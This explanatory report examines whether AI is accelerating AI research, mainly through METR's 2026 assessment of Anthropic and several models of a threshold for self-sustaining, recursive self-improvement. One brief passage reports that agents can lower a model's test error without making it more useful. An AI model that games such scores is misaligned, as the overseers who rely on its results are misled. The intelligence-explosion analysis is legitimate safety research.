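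ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, on the reasons for the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

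The redactions are some evidence that knowledge transfer matters. If Anthropic is right, its rivals don't yet have this knowledge and would make faster progress with it. But a company about to sell shares to the public also has ordinary reasons to protect its secrets. It might withhold a method that would help rivals only slightly, because publishing it would bring the company little benefit. The redactions therefore suggest that publication would increase transfer, but they don't show by how much.

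Secrecy also makes missing evidence hard to interpret. If outsiders find no sign of knowledge passing between two laboratories, the laboratories may share very little, or knowledge may pass through channels outsiders can't see. Stricter secrecy reduces the true entries in the matrix and makes the remaining ones harder to detect.

A sudden change in secrecy, such as Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on strategic papers, could be more informative. If rivals slowed down in the areas the embargo covered but not in others, that would suggest they had relied on the papers. If Google DeepMind later slowed down in the same areas, one explanation would be that rivals had made fewer improvements it could use. That would be evidence, rarely found in the other traces, that knowledge also flows back to the developer that published it.

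### Which entries can be bounded?

Existing evidence can show that some entries are probably above zero, but it can't show their size.

| Transfer | Available evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| From developers that publish methods or release weights | Papers, citations and derived models | Above zero for some receivers |
| From closed leaders to open followers | A lag of roughly four to seven months | Probably above zero |
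| From open followers to closed leaders | Open releases, but few details of how leaders train their models | Could be zero |
| Between closed leaders | Job changes and published papers | Probably above zero |
| Through a rival's model used as a tool | Share of research spending, if developers disclosed it | A rough estimate would be possible |

Estimates for whole fields put the total effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries well below 1. This sets a loose upper limit on one part of the transfer. For similar developers, knowledge from all rivals together adds less than 1 to a developer's row. In the earlier example, the total effect was 0.65, of which 0.35 came from the rival's knowledge. Dividing 0.35 by the developer's hardening of 0.7 gives a contribution of 0.5 to its row. The limit doesn't cover transfer through AI assistance, which matters most for recursive self-improvement.

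The most important missing measurement is how much knowledge flows from followers back to leaders. Suppose a leader and a follower each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and the follower gains 0.4 from the leader. Their network crosses the threshold only if the leader gains more than 0.225 from the follower. None of these traces can show whether the real flow is above that level.

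## What do measurements inside the laboratories show?

Measurements inside AI laboratories suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research. The most detailed ones come from Anthropic. Its models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had until October 2025, probably mostly because of AI assistance. But Anthropic was also adding staff and computing power, so the faster pace doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without more of either.

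### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether progress at Anthropic had accelerated, how much AI had contributed, and whether any bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. They also saw internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR published its assessment on 5 November, after Anthropic had made redactions to the full report of about 100 pages.

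The main evidence that remained public is a capability score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model can get a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests with Epoch AI's public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

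Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time, one for the earlier period and one for the later, and dividing the second slope by the first. If its models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. METR's main estimate of the ratio is 1.9, which means that Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

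| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them |

### How firm is the doubling?

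The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Benchmark scores have no natural unit, so stretching the upper end of the scale makes recent progress look faster, and compressing it does the opposite.

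The estimate also depends on models that the public has never used. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document Anthropic published about the model, put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

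METR found that the newer models made a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible than a single jump. In a post on METR's findings, Mowshowitz says one could validly argue from the released models alone that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but that this argument fails once the internal models are added. Anyone tracking product launches would have had much weaker evidence of acceleration than Anthropic's own staff.

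METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which could explain part of the increase. If the earlier pace had been a third higher, the same recent progress would give a ratio of about 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR also gets an estimate of about 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), but this doesn't prove that the baseline was slow. Other developers may have improved faster than Anthropic before October 2025, or more slowly since then. The comparison may also have left out their best models, if METR had unreleased scores only for Anthropic.

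The AECI also over-represents tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has probably improved most, so METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. This bias matters less for AI research than for the whole economy, because much of the work of building models has a measurable result, such as how fast a program runs, although choosing which experiment to run next does not. METR also sees some signs that AECI growth has at times understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

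### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

METR starts by expecting that progress will not accelerate much. Ideas get harder to find, and past progress relied on growing compute, so a marked acceleration probably requires some other input to have grown very fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

METR is confident that growth in training compute had not sped up enough to explain the change. That leaves AI assistance, more staff, more compute for experiments and perhaps a run of good ideas. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

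METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025, but that AI's share had grown to about 80 per cent by October 2026. The 80 per cent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. Outsiders can't repeat the reasoning because some of the evidence METR used to weigh the explanations is redacted.

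If the earlier pace is 1 and the current pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. AI would account for 0.72 of it and other causes for 0.18, so without the additional AI help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. If the true acceleration is only 1.3, AI's contribution falls to 0.24, and if it is 3, AI's contribution rises to 1.6. These figures exclude the help researchers already had from AI before October 2025, which is part of the baseline.

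Most of this help still consisted of assisting human researchers. METR heard that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller role, though there were signs that this would soon change. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat quotes his promise that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

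### A change of pace that compute did not cause

Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast without a matching speedup in the growth of training compute. That growth is one of the most common ways to judge how fast AI is advancing, but anyone relying on it would have missed this change. This is a problem for investment figures even when they are used to estimate the pace of progress, which is their best use.

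Money may still have contributed in other ways. Developers have to pay for new researchers' salaries and the chips their experiments use. Coding agents cost money too, since they run on computing power that the company could have sold or used for something else. A developer could speed up its research by spending much more on running agents, without changing how fast its training runs grow. That spending would have helped cause the acceleration, but developers rarely publish how much they spend on running agents.

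METR's finding also doesn't mean that Anthropic accelerated on a fixed stock of chips, because its training compute kept growing.

### Why a doubled pace may still be below the threshold

Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI's contribution to grow faster than research gets harder, and METR's two main figures don't show whether it does. If the pace of research rose 1.9-fold over one year, it grew by ln 1.9, or 0.64, on a logarithmic scale. If AI contributed 80 per cent of that, its contribution was 0.51. The next table shows two hypothetical developers that match both figures.

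| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | +0.51 | +0.51 |
| More staff, chips and other inputs | +0.43 | +0.83 |
| Growing difficulty of research | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Growth in pace | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Reproduction number | 1.7 | 0.73 |

The reproduction number is the first row divided by the third, ignoring the sign. If both developers stopped adding staff and chips, A's research would still speed up by about 23 per cent over the next year, while B's would slow down by about 17 per cent. Before they stopped, an evaluator who measured only the pace of research and AI's share of the increase could not tell the two developers apart.

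Another difficulty is that fitting two straight lines gives only one average pace for each period. A developer whose pace jumped to 1.9 and stayed there would get the same result as one whose pace rose steadily from 1.3 to 2.5 over the year, although only the second is still accelerating. The first could happen if all its researchers started using coding agents within a few months, after which the gain would stop growing until better agents arrived. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, and these signs are more relevant to the threshold than the average of 1.9.

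METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. That makes continued acceleration more plausible. However, METR is not confident in its assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data.

Anthropic's safety rules use a different kind of threshold, based on how much AI speeds up research. In August, the public version of its risk report said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from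 the models of 15 July was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold as well. A doubling of pace is a reasonable trigger for extra precautions, but developer B almost reaches it with a reproduction number well below 1.

### What researchers report about themselves

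Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the company's overall pace would suggest. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji and estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress.

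Individuals can work 12 times as fast with AI while their company's pace only doubles. Suppose half of the time spent developing a model goes to steps that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other steps are unchanged. Development then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI made the faster steps instantaneous, development would run only twice as fast. A researcher can now set up an experiment in an afternoon, but the experiment may still have to wait for a training run.

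It is also unclear what employees mean by such a number. Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this literally means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain this large very unlikely and would expect transformative AI much sooner if it were real.

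METR had criticised Anthropic's surveys before, in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based this partly on other evidence.

Technical workers elsewhere report smaller gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks that were not worth the time before. An analyst who can draw ten charts in the time one used to take gains little if a reader needs only two. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as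 valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives some tentative reasons to doubt that the gains are this large.

### Trials

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems because researchers measure the work instead of asking people about it. METR's first trial used data from February to June 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20 per cent slower. This is a reason not to assume that AI always helps, but the tools tested are now well over a year old, and the participants were programmers rather than AI researchers.

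METR began a larger trial in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why its results are unreliable. More and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If they were those who gained most from AI, the trial would have underestimated its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to measure how long each task took.

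A newer design compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, or trains an existing model further on new data. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of roughly 1.8 times.

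This comes closer than the earlier studies to the trial that Cunningham and colleagues asked for, because it measures how much a better model adds to research. Dividing the logarithm of the speedup by the capability gap would turn the result into an elasticity. If Fable 5 were 10 ECI points ahead, the elasticity would be ln 1.8 ÷ 10, or about 0.06, on the scale used earlier for revenue. The actual gap would have to come from benchmark scores for the two models.

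However, the result comes from a single task on which progress is unusually easy to measure. The measured time also included only active human work. In a laboratory, the time that agents and training runs take matters too, and a better model may not shorten it.

### Shares of work, lines of code and results

Anthropic also said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (added to its shared code) in May. In September it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. According to Mowshowitz, Todd has extended the trend and expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027.

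Such shares show that Anthropic is handing over more work to AI, but they can rise without any effect on progress. Suppose a laboratory's staff complete 100 projects a year, and its AI systems then complete another 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26 per cent, but the staff do as much as before and the next model may be no better. If the AI systems had instead taken over only the most important of the 100 projects, their share would have been 1 per cent.

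The volume of code has the same weakness, although Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thinks it is quite informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa argues that if each line is as useful and concise as before, every standard model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

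Kwa's argument depends on how far coding can substitute for other work. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on everything else, and AI makes coding instantaneous. If every experiment needs fixed amounts of both, the researcher can spend the whole day on everything else and run twice as many experiments, using only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that researchers are using extra code in place of some other work, for instance by testing ideas instead of thinking them through. In a common economic model of substitution, with coding as half of the job, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

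But people may write code they don't need when writing it takes almost no effort. If only half of the additional code is useful, useful code rises 4.5-fold rather than eightfold, and the same model gives a factor of about 2.1. One reply to Kwa describes a team that can now test product ideas more quickly but finds good ones about as often as before. The extra code mostly makes failed ideas quicker to test, which has some value, but much less than the increase in code suggests.

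Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between code and finished software, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads. Much of the gain was evidently lost in the steps between writing code and producing something people use. In an AI laboratory, the equivalent steps are review, testing and training, which determine how much of an improvement reaches the next model. A count of merged code measures work that has passed review but has not yet gone through testing and training.

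### Interests and access

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR did its assessment. The company's prospectus presents closing the loop as central to its business, so a finding that AI already speeds up its research could help it attract investors. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does accept access to models and free use of them from AI companies, so it isn't entirely independent of the companies it studies.

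Anthropic's earlier statements don't fit the suspicion very well. METR found that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration, and a company trying to impress investors would probably exaggerate it. But Anthropic also has an incentive to report a low number in a safety report, because a higher one could oblige it to take further precautions. McCandlish says work on the assessment began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating.

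People also disagree about what the redacted evidence would add. Mowshowitz believes the case is stronger than the public version suggests, and wants Congress to obtain the full report. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything might therefore leave the 80 per cent estimate as uncertain as it is now, though other researchers could try to improve it.

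The assessment covers only one company, and part of Anthropic's acceleration could have come from methods that its rivals discovered. Anthropic has separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and evaluators with similar access to other developers could repeat METR's calculation there. If several developers had sped up at about the same time without faster growth in training compute, a slow start or a good year of hiring at Anthropic would be much less likely to explain its acceleration.

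## How far from the threshold do current estimates put AI development?

Published estimates put AI development below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, with feedback about a tenth to half as strong as needed. If AI did all AI research, similar data would put the feedback slightly above or below the threshold. The estimates disagree largely because nobody has measured how much a gain in AI capability adds to research effort.

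### The basic calculation

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their threshold condition, under which AI progress sustains its own acceleration if three elasticities multiply to more than 1. They get a value of 1 for the first, the return to research, by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year.

The second is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. They use the same value as for training compute, about 6.5, because they assume that halving the compute a model needs has the same effect as doubling the compute it gets. The third is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, for which there is almost no evidence. To reach the threshold, it would have to exceed

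1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

To reach the threshold, each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would alone have to increase the amount of research Anthropic gets done by about 15 per cent.

To get a rough idea of the actual figure, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not yet shown a clear gain from AI. If uplift went from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, each point added

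ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087

or about 9 per cent. The three elasticities then multiply to 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. This is the reproduction number, and the feedback would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to bring it to 1.

In their note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

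### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. The alternative values for efficiency growth come from studies collected by Cunningham and colleagues, and those for uplift come from METR's survey of technical workers and Anthropic's staff polls. The alternative values for the other two inputs are illustrative.

| Input | Value used | Alternatives | Reproduction number | Value needed to reach 1 |
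|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 1.5- to 10-fold | 0.21 to 1.18 | 7-fold |
| Yearly growth in research effort | 3-fold | 5- to 2-fold | 0.38 to 0.89 | 1.9-fold |
| Elasticity of capability | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0.28 | 11.5 |
| Uplift over 16 ECI points | 4-fold | 1.4- to 12-fold | 0.14 to 1.01 | Just under 12-fold |

Two alternatives would each reach the threshold on its own, but both are doubtful. Anthropic's staff gave the twelvefold figure in October 2026 for a model newer than Opus 4.8, so the gain covers more than 16 points. If that model were 24 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reproduction number would be 0.67.

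Tenfold annual growth in efficiency is hard to reconcile with the other inputs. With an elasticity of 6.5, it would add 15 ECI points a year. Training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, would add about 10 more. That makes about 25 points a year, but the best score has risen by only about 14. Matching that rise would require an elasticity of about 3.7, which would again give a reproduction number of 0.67. Tenfold growth fits an elasticity of 6.5 only if training compute has stopped growing. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but there is little data on other recent models.

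The elasticity of 6.5 could also be wrong if better algorithms and more compute aren't interchangeable. They may not be, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithmic gains are much larger in big models than in small ones. In that case, studies of training compute would be little help in estimating how better algorithms affect capability at a fixed scale.

### Why a researcher's uplift overstates research effort

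Making each researcher four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounted for about a third of the cost of training models. If a developer divides its budget sensibly, a one per cent increase in its researchers' output raises research effort by only about a third of one per cent. A fourfold increase in their output then raises effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 2.9 per cent per ECI point, and the reproduction number falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

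Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is even smaller.

Their paper also suggests a way to avoid surveys altogether, which is to look at how much developers spend on running AI agents for research. A more capable agent is treated as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones. In symbols, the effective number of AI researchers is K × C^γ, where K is the compute that runs them and C is their capability. The elasticity of research effort with respect to capability is then

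γ × agents' share of research spending

Estimates from 2023 of how far extra computation can make up for a weaker model imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. If agents account for 10 per cent of research spending, the elasticity is 0.015 to 0.03, and the reproduction number is 0.10 to 0.20. To reach the threshold, agents would have to account for about half of research spending if γ is 0.3, and more than 100 per cent if it is 0.15.

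These values of γ seem low for research. They imply that between 11 and 120 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could replace one copy of Claude Opus 4.8. That may be true of simple programming tasks, but on a hard research problem, even an unlimited number of copies of the older model might not be enough. Developers also don't publish the share they spend on agents, so this method requires estimating two unknown quantities instead of one.

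### Averages can hide a recent rise

The 9 per cent figure is an average over about two years of AI progress, and the most recent points may have added much more than the earlier ones. If uplift had reached only 1.3-fold after the first eight points and then risen to fourfold over the next eight, the reproduction number would have been 0.21 in the first half and 0.91 in the second, with the average still 0.56. If AI had added nothing in the first half, the number for the second half would be 1.13.

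There are signs of such a rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 per cent, so most of the agents' contribution came near the end of the period. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of capability on research is probably increasing, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

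But rapid growth in the use of agents also means research effort has been growing faster than the calibration assumes, which lowers the estimated return to research. If effort grew fivefold a year in the second half of the example, with efficiency still tripling, the reproduction number would be 0.62 instead of 0.91.

### Why Naam finds a wider gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts the current reproduction number at 0.1 to 0.2. The formula from Cunningham and colleagues gives almost the same range if a two- to fourfold uplift applies only to researchers' work, which is a third of the total effort. That correction is large enough to account for the difference between 0.56 and Naam's range.

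Naam also doubts that AI can do much research by itself. According to OpenAI's internal data, its models working without human help succeeded only 86 per cent of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80 per cent on tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Mythos Preview had the same success rate on three-hour tasks, and extrapolating from benchmark scores gives about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam concedes that the tasks aren't the same, but the 16-fold gap suggests that benchmarks greatly overstate how independently AI can do real research. In Anthropic's data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

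This is good evidence that full automation is some way off, but weaker evidence about the feedback, because a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes could still double a researcher's output. OpenAI's figure for July was about the same as its average for the first seven months of the year, which could mean that better models had not made research agents more independent, or that researchers gave better agents harder work. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

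### If AI did all the research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. They argue that the return to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which extends their work.

Under full automation, a fixed stock of chips supplies research labour in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, so the reproduction number equals the return to research. With the inputs from Cunningham and colleagues, it would rise from 0.56 to the threshold of 1.0, even if progress made models more numerous but no more capable. The lowest and highest estimates of efficiency growth would give 0.37 and 2.1. An estimate below the threshold today is therefore compatible with the view that acceleration is plausible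 after full automation.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* looks at how large the initial speedup would be and how far software is from its limits. Both papers draw heavily on the same estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so their agreement about returns to research isn't independent confirmation.

In October 2026, Tadepalli published an estimate that doesn't assume full automation. His model requires both the range of research tasks AI can do and the work each chip delivers to grow fast enough. He measures the range of tasks using METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months, and assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a power law. This means each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the tasks AI can't yet do. If that fraction were 30 per cent, two doublings would cut the share of tasks left to humans from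 50 per cent to 35 and then to about 25.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return from doing more kinds of tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Return from doing more work per chip | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

An explosion requires both returns to be above 1. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their likely ranges, both were above 1 in 49 per cent of cases. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is growing. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest growth. Knowing the growth rate would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would resolve 24 per cent.

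Tadepalli's condition describes where the feedback would end up as AI technology keeps advancing, so the 49 per cent is not the chance that AI progress is accelerating by itself now. In his model, progress above the threshold goes to infinity in finite time, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity in finite time. His model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

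### Whether compute limits the loop

A shortage of chips for experiments could keep fully automated research below the threshold. Whitfill and Wu analyse this problem using the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily a developer can replace one with the other. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, for instance through more careful choice of experiments, but if it is below 1, compute eventually limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

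The next table shows what this means for a hypothetical laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, where labour and compute initially matter equally.

| Research labour | Effort if the elasticity is 2.58 | Effort if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times as much | 35 times | 1.98 times |

In the second column, effort can never more than double. Whitfill and Wu show that explosive growth would then require research to become easier as it advances, enough for progress to accelerate even without AI, which they find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the threshold condition is the one Eth and Davidson use.

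Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of four developers. Their basic version gave 2.58, because chips became much cheaper relative to wages and developers used far more compute per researcher. The alternative version counts how many experiments a developer can run at the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

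The data aren't good enough to determine which version is right. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every developer's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate implies that experiments and other research at OpenAI cost about nine times as much as final training runs that year. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the first estimate, but a change in the true ratio would affect both, especially the second, because assuming a fixed ratio also fixes the number of large experiments a developer can run.

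If compute and labour are hard to substitute for each other, feedback could look strong now but weaken later. In the table's second column, the first tenfold increase in labour raises effort by 80 per cent, and the next raises it by less than 10 per cent.

### Losses along the way

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to offset much of the gain. He argues that recursive self-improvement requires that models can keep improving their successors, that each improvement makes the next one larger, and that the process doesn't become less efficient as it continues. He expects all three conditions to fail in practice, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

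One reason is that agents are best at improving a single score. An agent can lower a model's error on a test set without making the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model's other abilities. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful product, Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.

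He also expects more repetition and waste as developers add agents, and some evidence supports this. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites Toby Ord's analysis of OpenAI's results on one benchmark, SEC-Bench Pro. To reach the same score as one agent, four agents had to generate about twice as much text in total, and 16 agents about four times as much. Each of the 16 therefore generated about a quarter as much text as the single agent, so together they could finish at most about four times as fast. In the Jones model, this corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

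Cunningham and colleagues report similar limits on what spending can achieve. In a METR study, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. For human contributors, each 1 per cent speedup cost about $2,500, and returns fell much more slowly. The estimate of the agents' returns comes from a single run.

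In Burtsev's terms, most of these losses reduce operational closure, so less of the potential gain reaches the next system. Stronger gains could overcome a constant loss. Lambert's argument is stronger if losses grow as developers rely more on AI, but Burtsev assumes the opposite in his simulations.

### What METR's November assessment changes

None of these estimates reflects METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, which fits poorly with a single straight line, though Lambert could reply that one jump doesn't show that progress is exponential. The doubling may also have come sooner than many forecasters expected. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by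 2029. A doubling at one company doesn't meet that standard, but it makes those probabilities look low.

The assessment also undermines a convenient assumption in the calibration, that efficiency grows at a steady rate. If that rate is rising, the return to research needs another term:

return = [growth in efficiency + rise in growth rate ÷ (1 − self-feedback elasticity)] ÷ growth in effort

Suppose that efficiency and effort both triple over a year, and that efficiency's growth rate rises 1.9-fold, or 0.64 in logarithms. With a self-feedback elasticity of 0.5, the return is (1.10 + 0.64 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1.10, or about 2.2, compared with 1 if the growth rate had stayed constant. If each ECI point also brought 9 per cent more effort, the reproduction number would be 1.2, above the threshold. But if agents had made effort grow ninefold instead of threefold, the return would be about 1.1 and the reproduction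 number 0.6. The same acceleration could therefore put Anthropic on either side of the threshold, and we can't tell which without knowing how much agents add to research effort.

### Testing the next generation directly

Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes a test that doesn't require estimating the elasticities separately. The test is whether an AI system helps produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same resources. He counts this as recursive self-improvement only if it continues over several generations.

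The improvement has to be of similar size relative to the system that makes it. Suppose an older model's agents use 1,000 chip-hours to cut the cost of training that model by 10 per cent. The newer model's agents then have to cut the cost of their own, already improved training method by another 10 per cent. If they need only 900 chip-hours, the newer model passes this round of the test. If both sets of agents worked on the old method, the newer ones might easily use fewer chip-hours even though further improvements had become harder. METR's pilot trial gave two Claude models the same script to speed up, so it covers only part of the test.

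If a laboratory with a fixed number of staff and chips passed Sunehag's test round after round, each comparable improvement would take less time than the last. This is close to the definition of self-sustaining acceleration. The test still works when staff and chips are growing, because it measures work instead of time.

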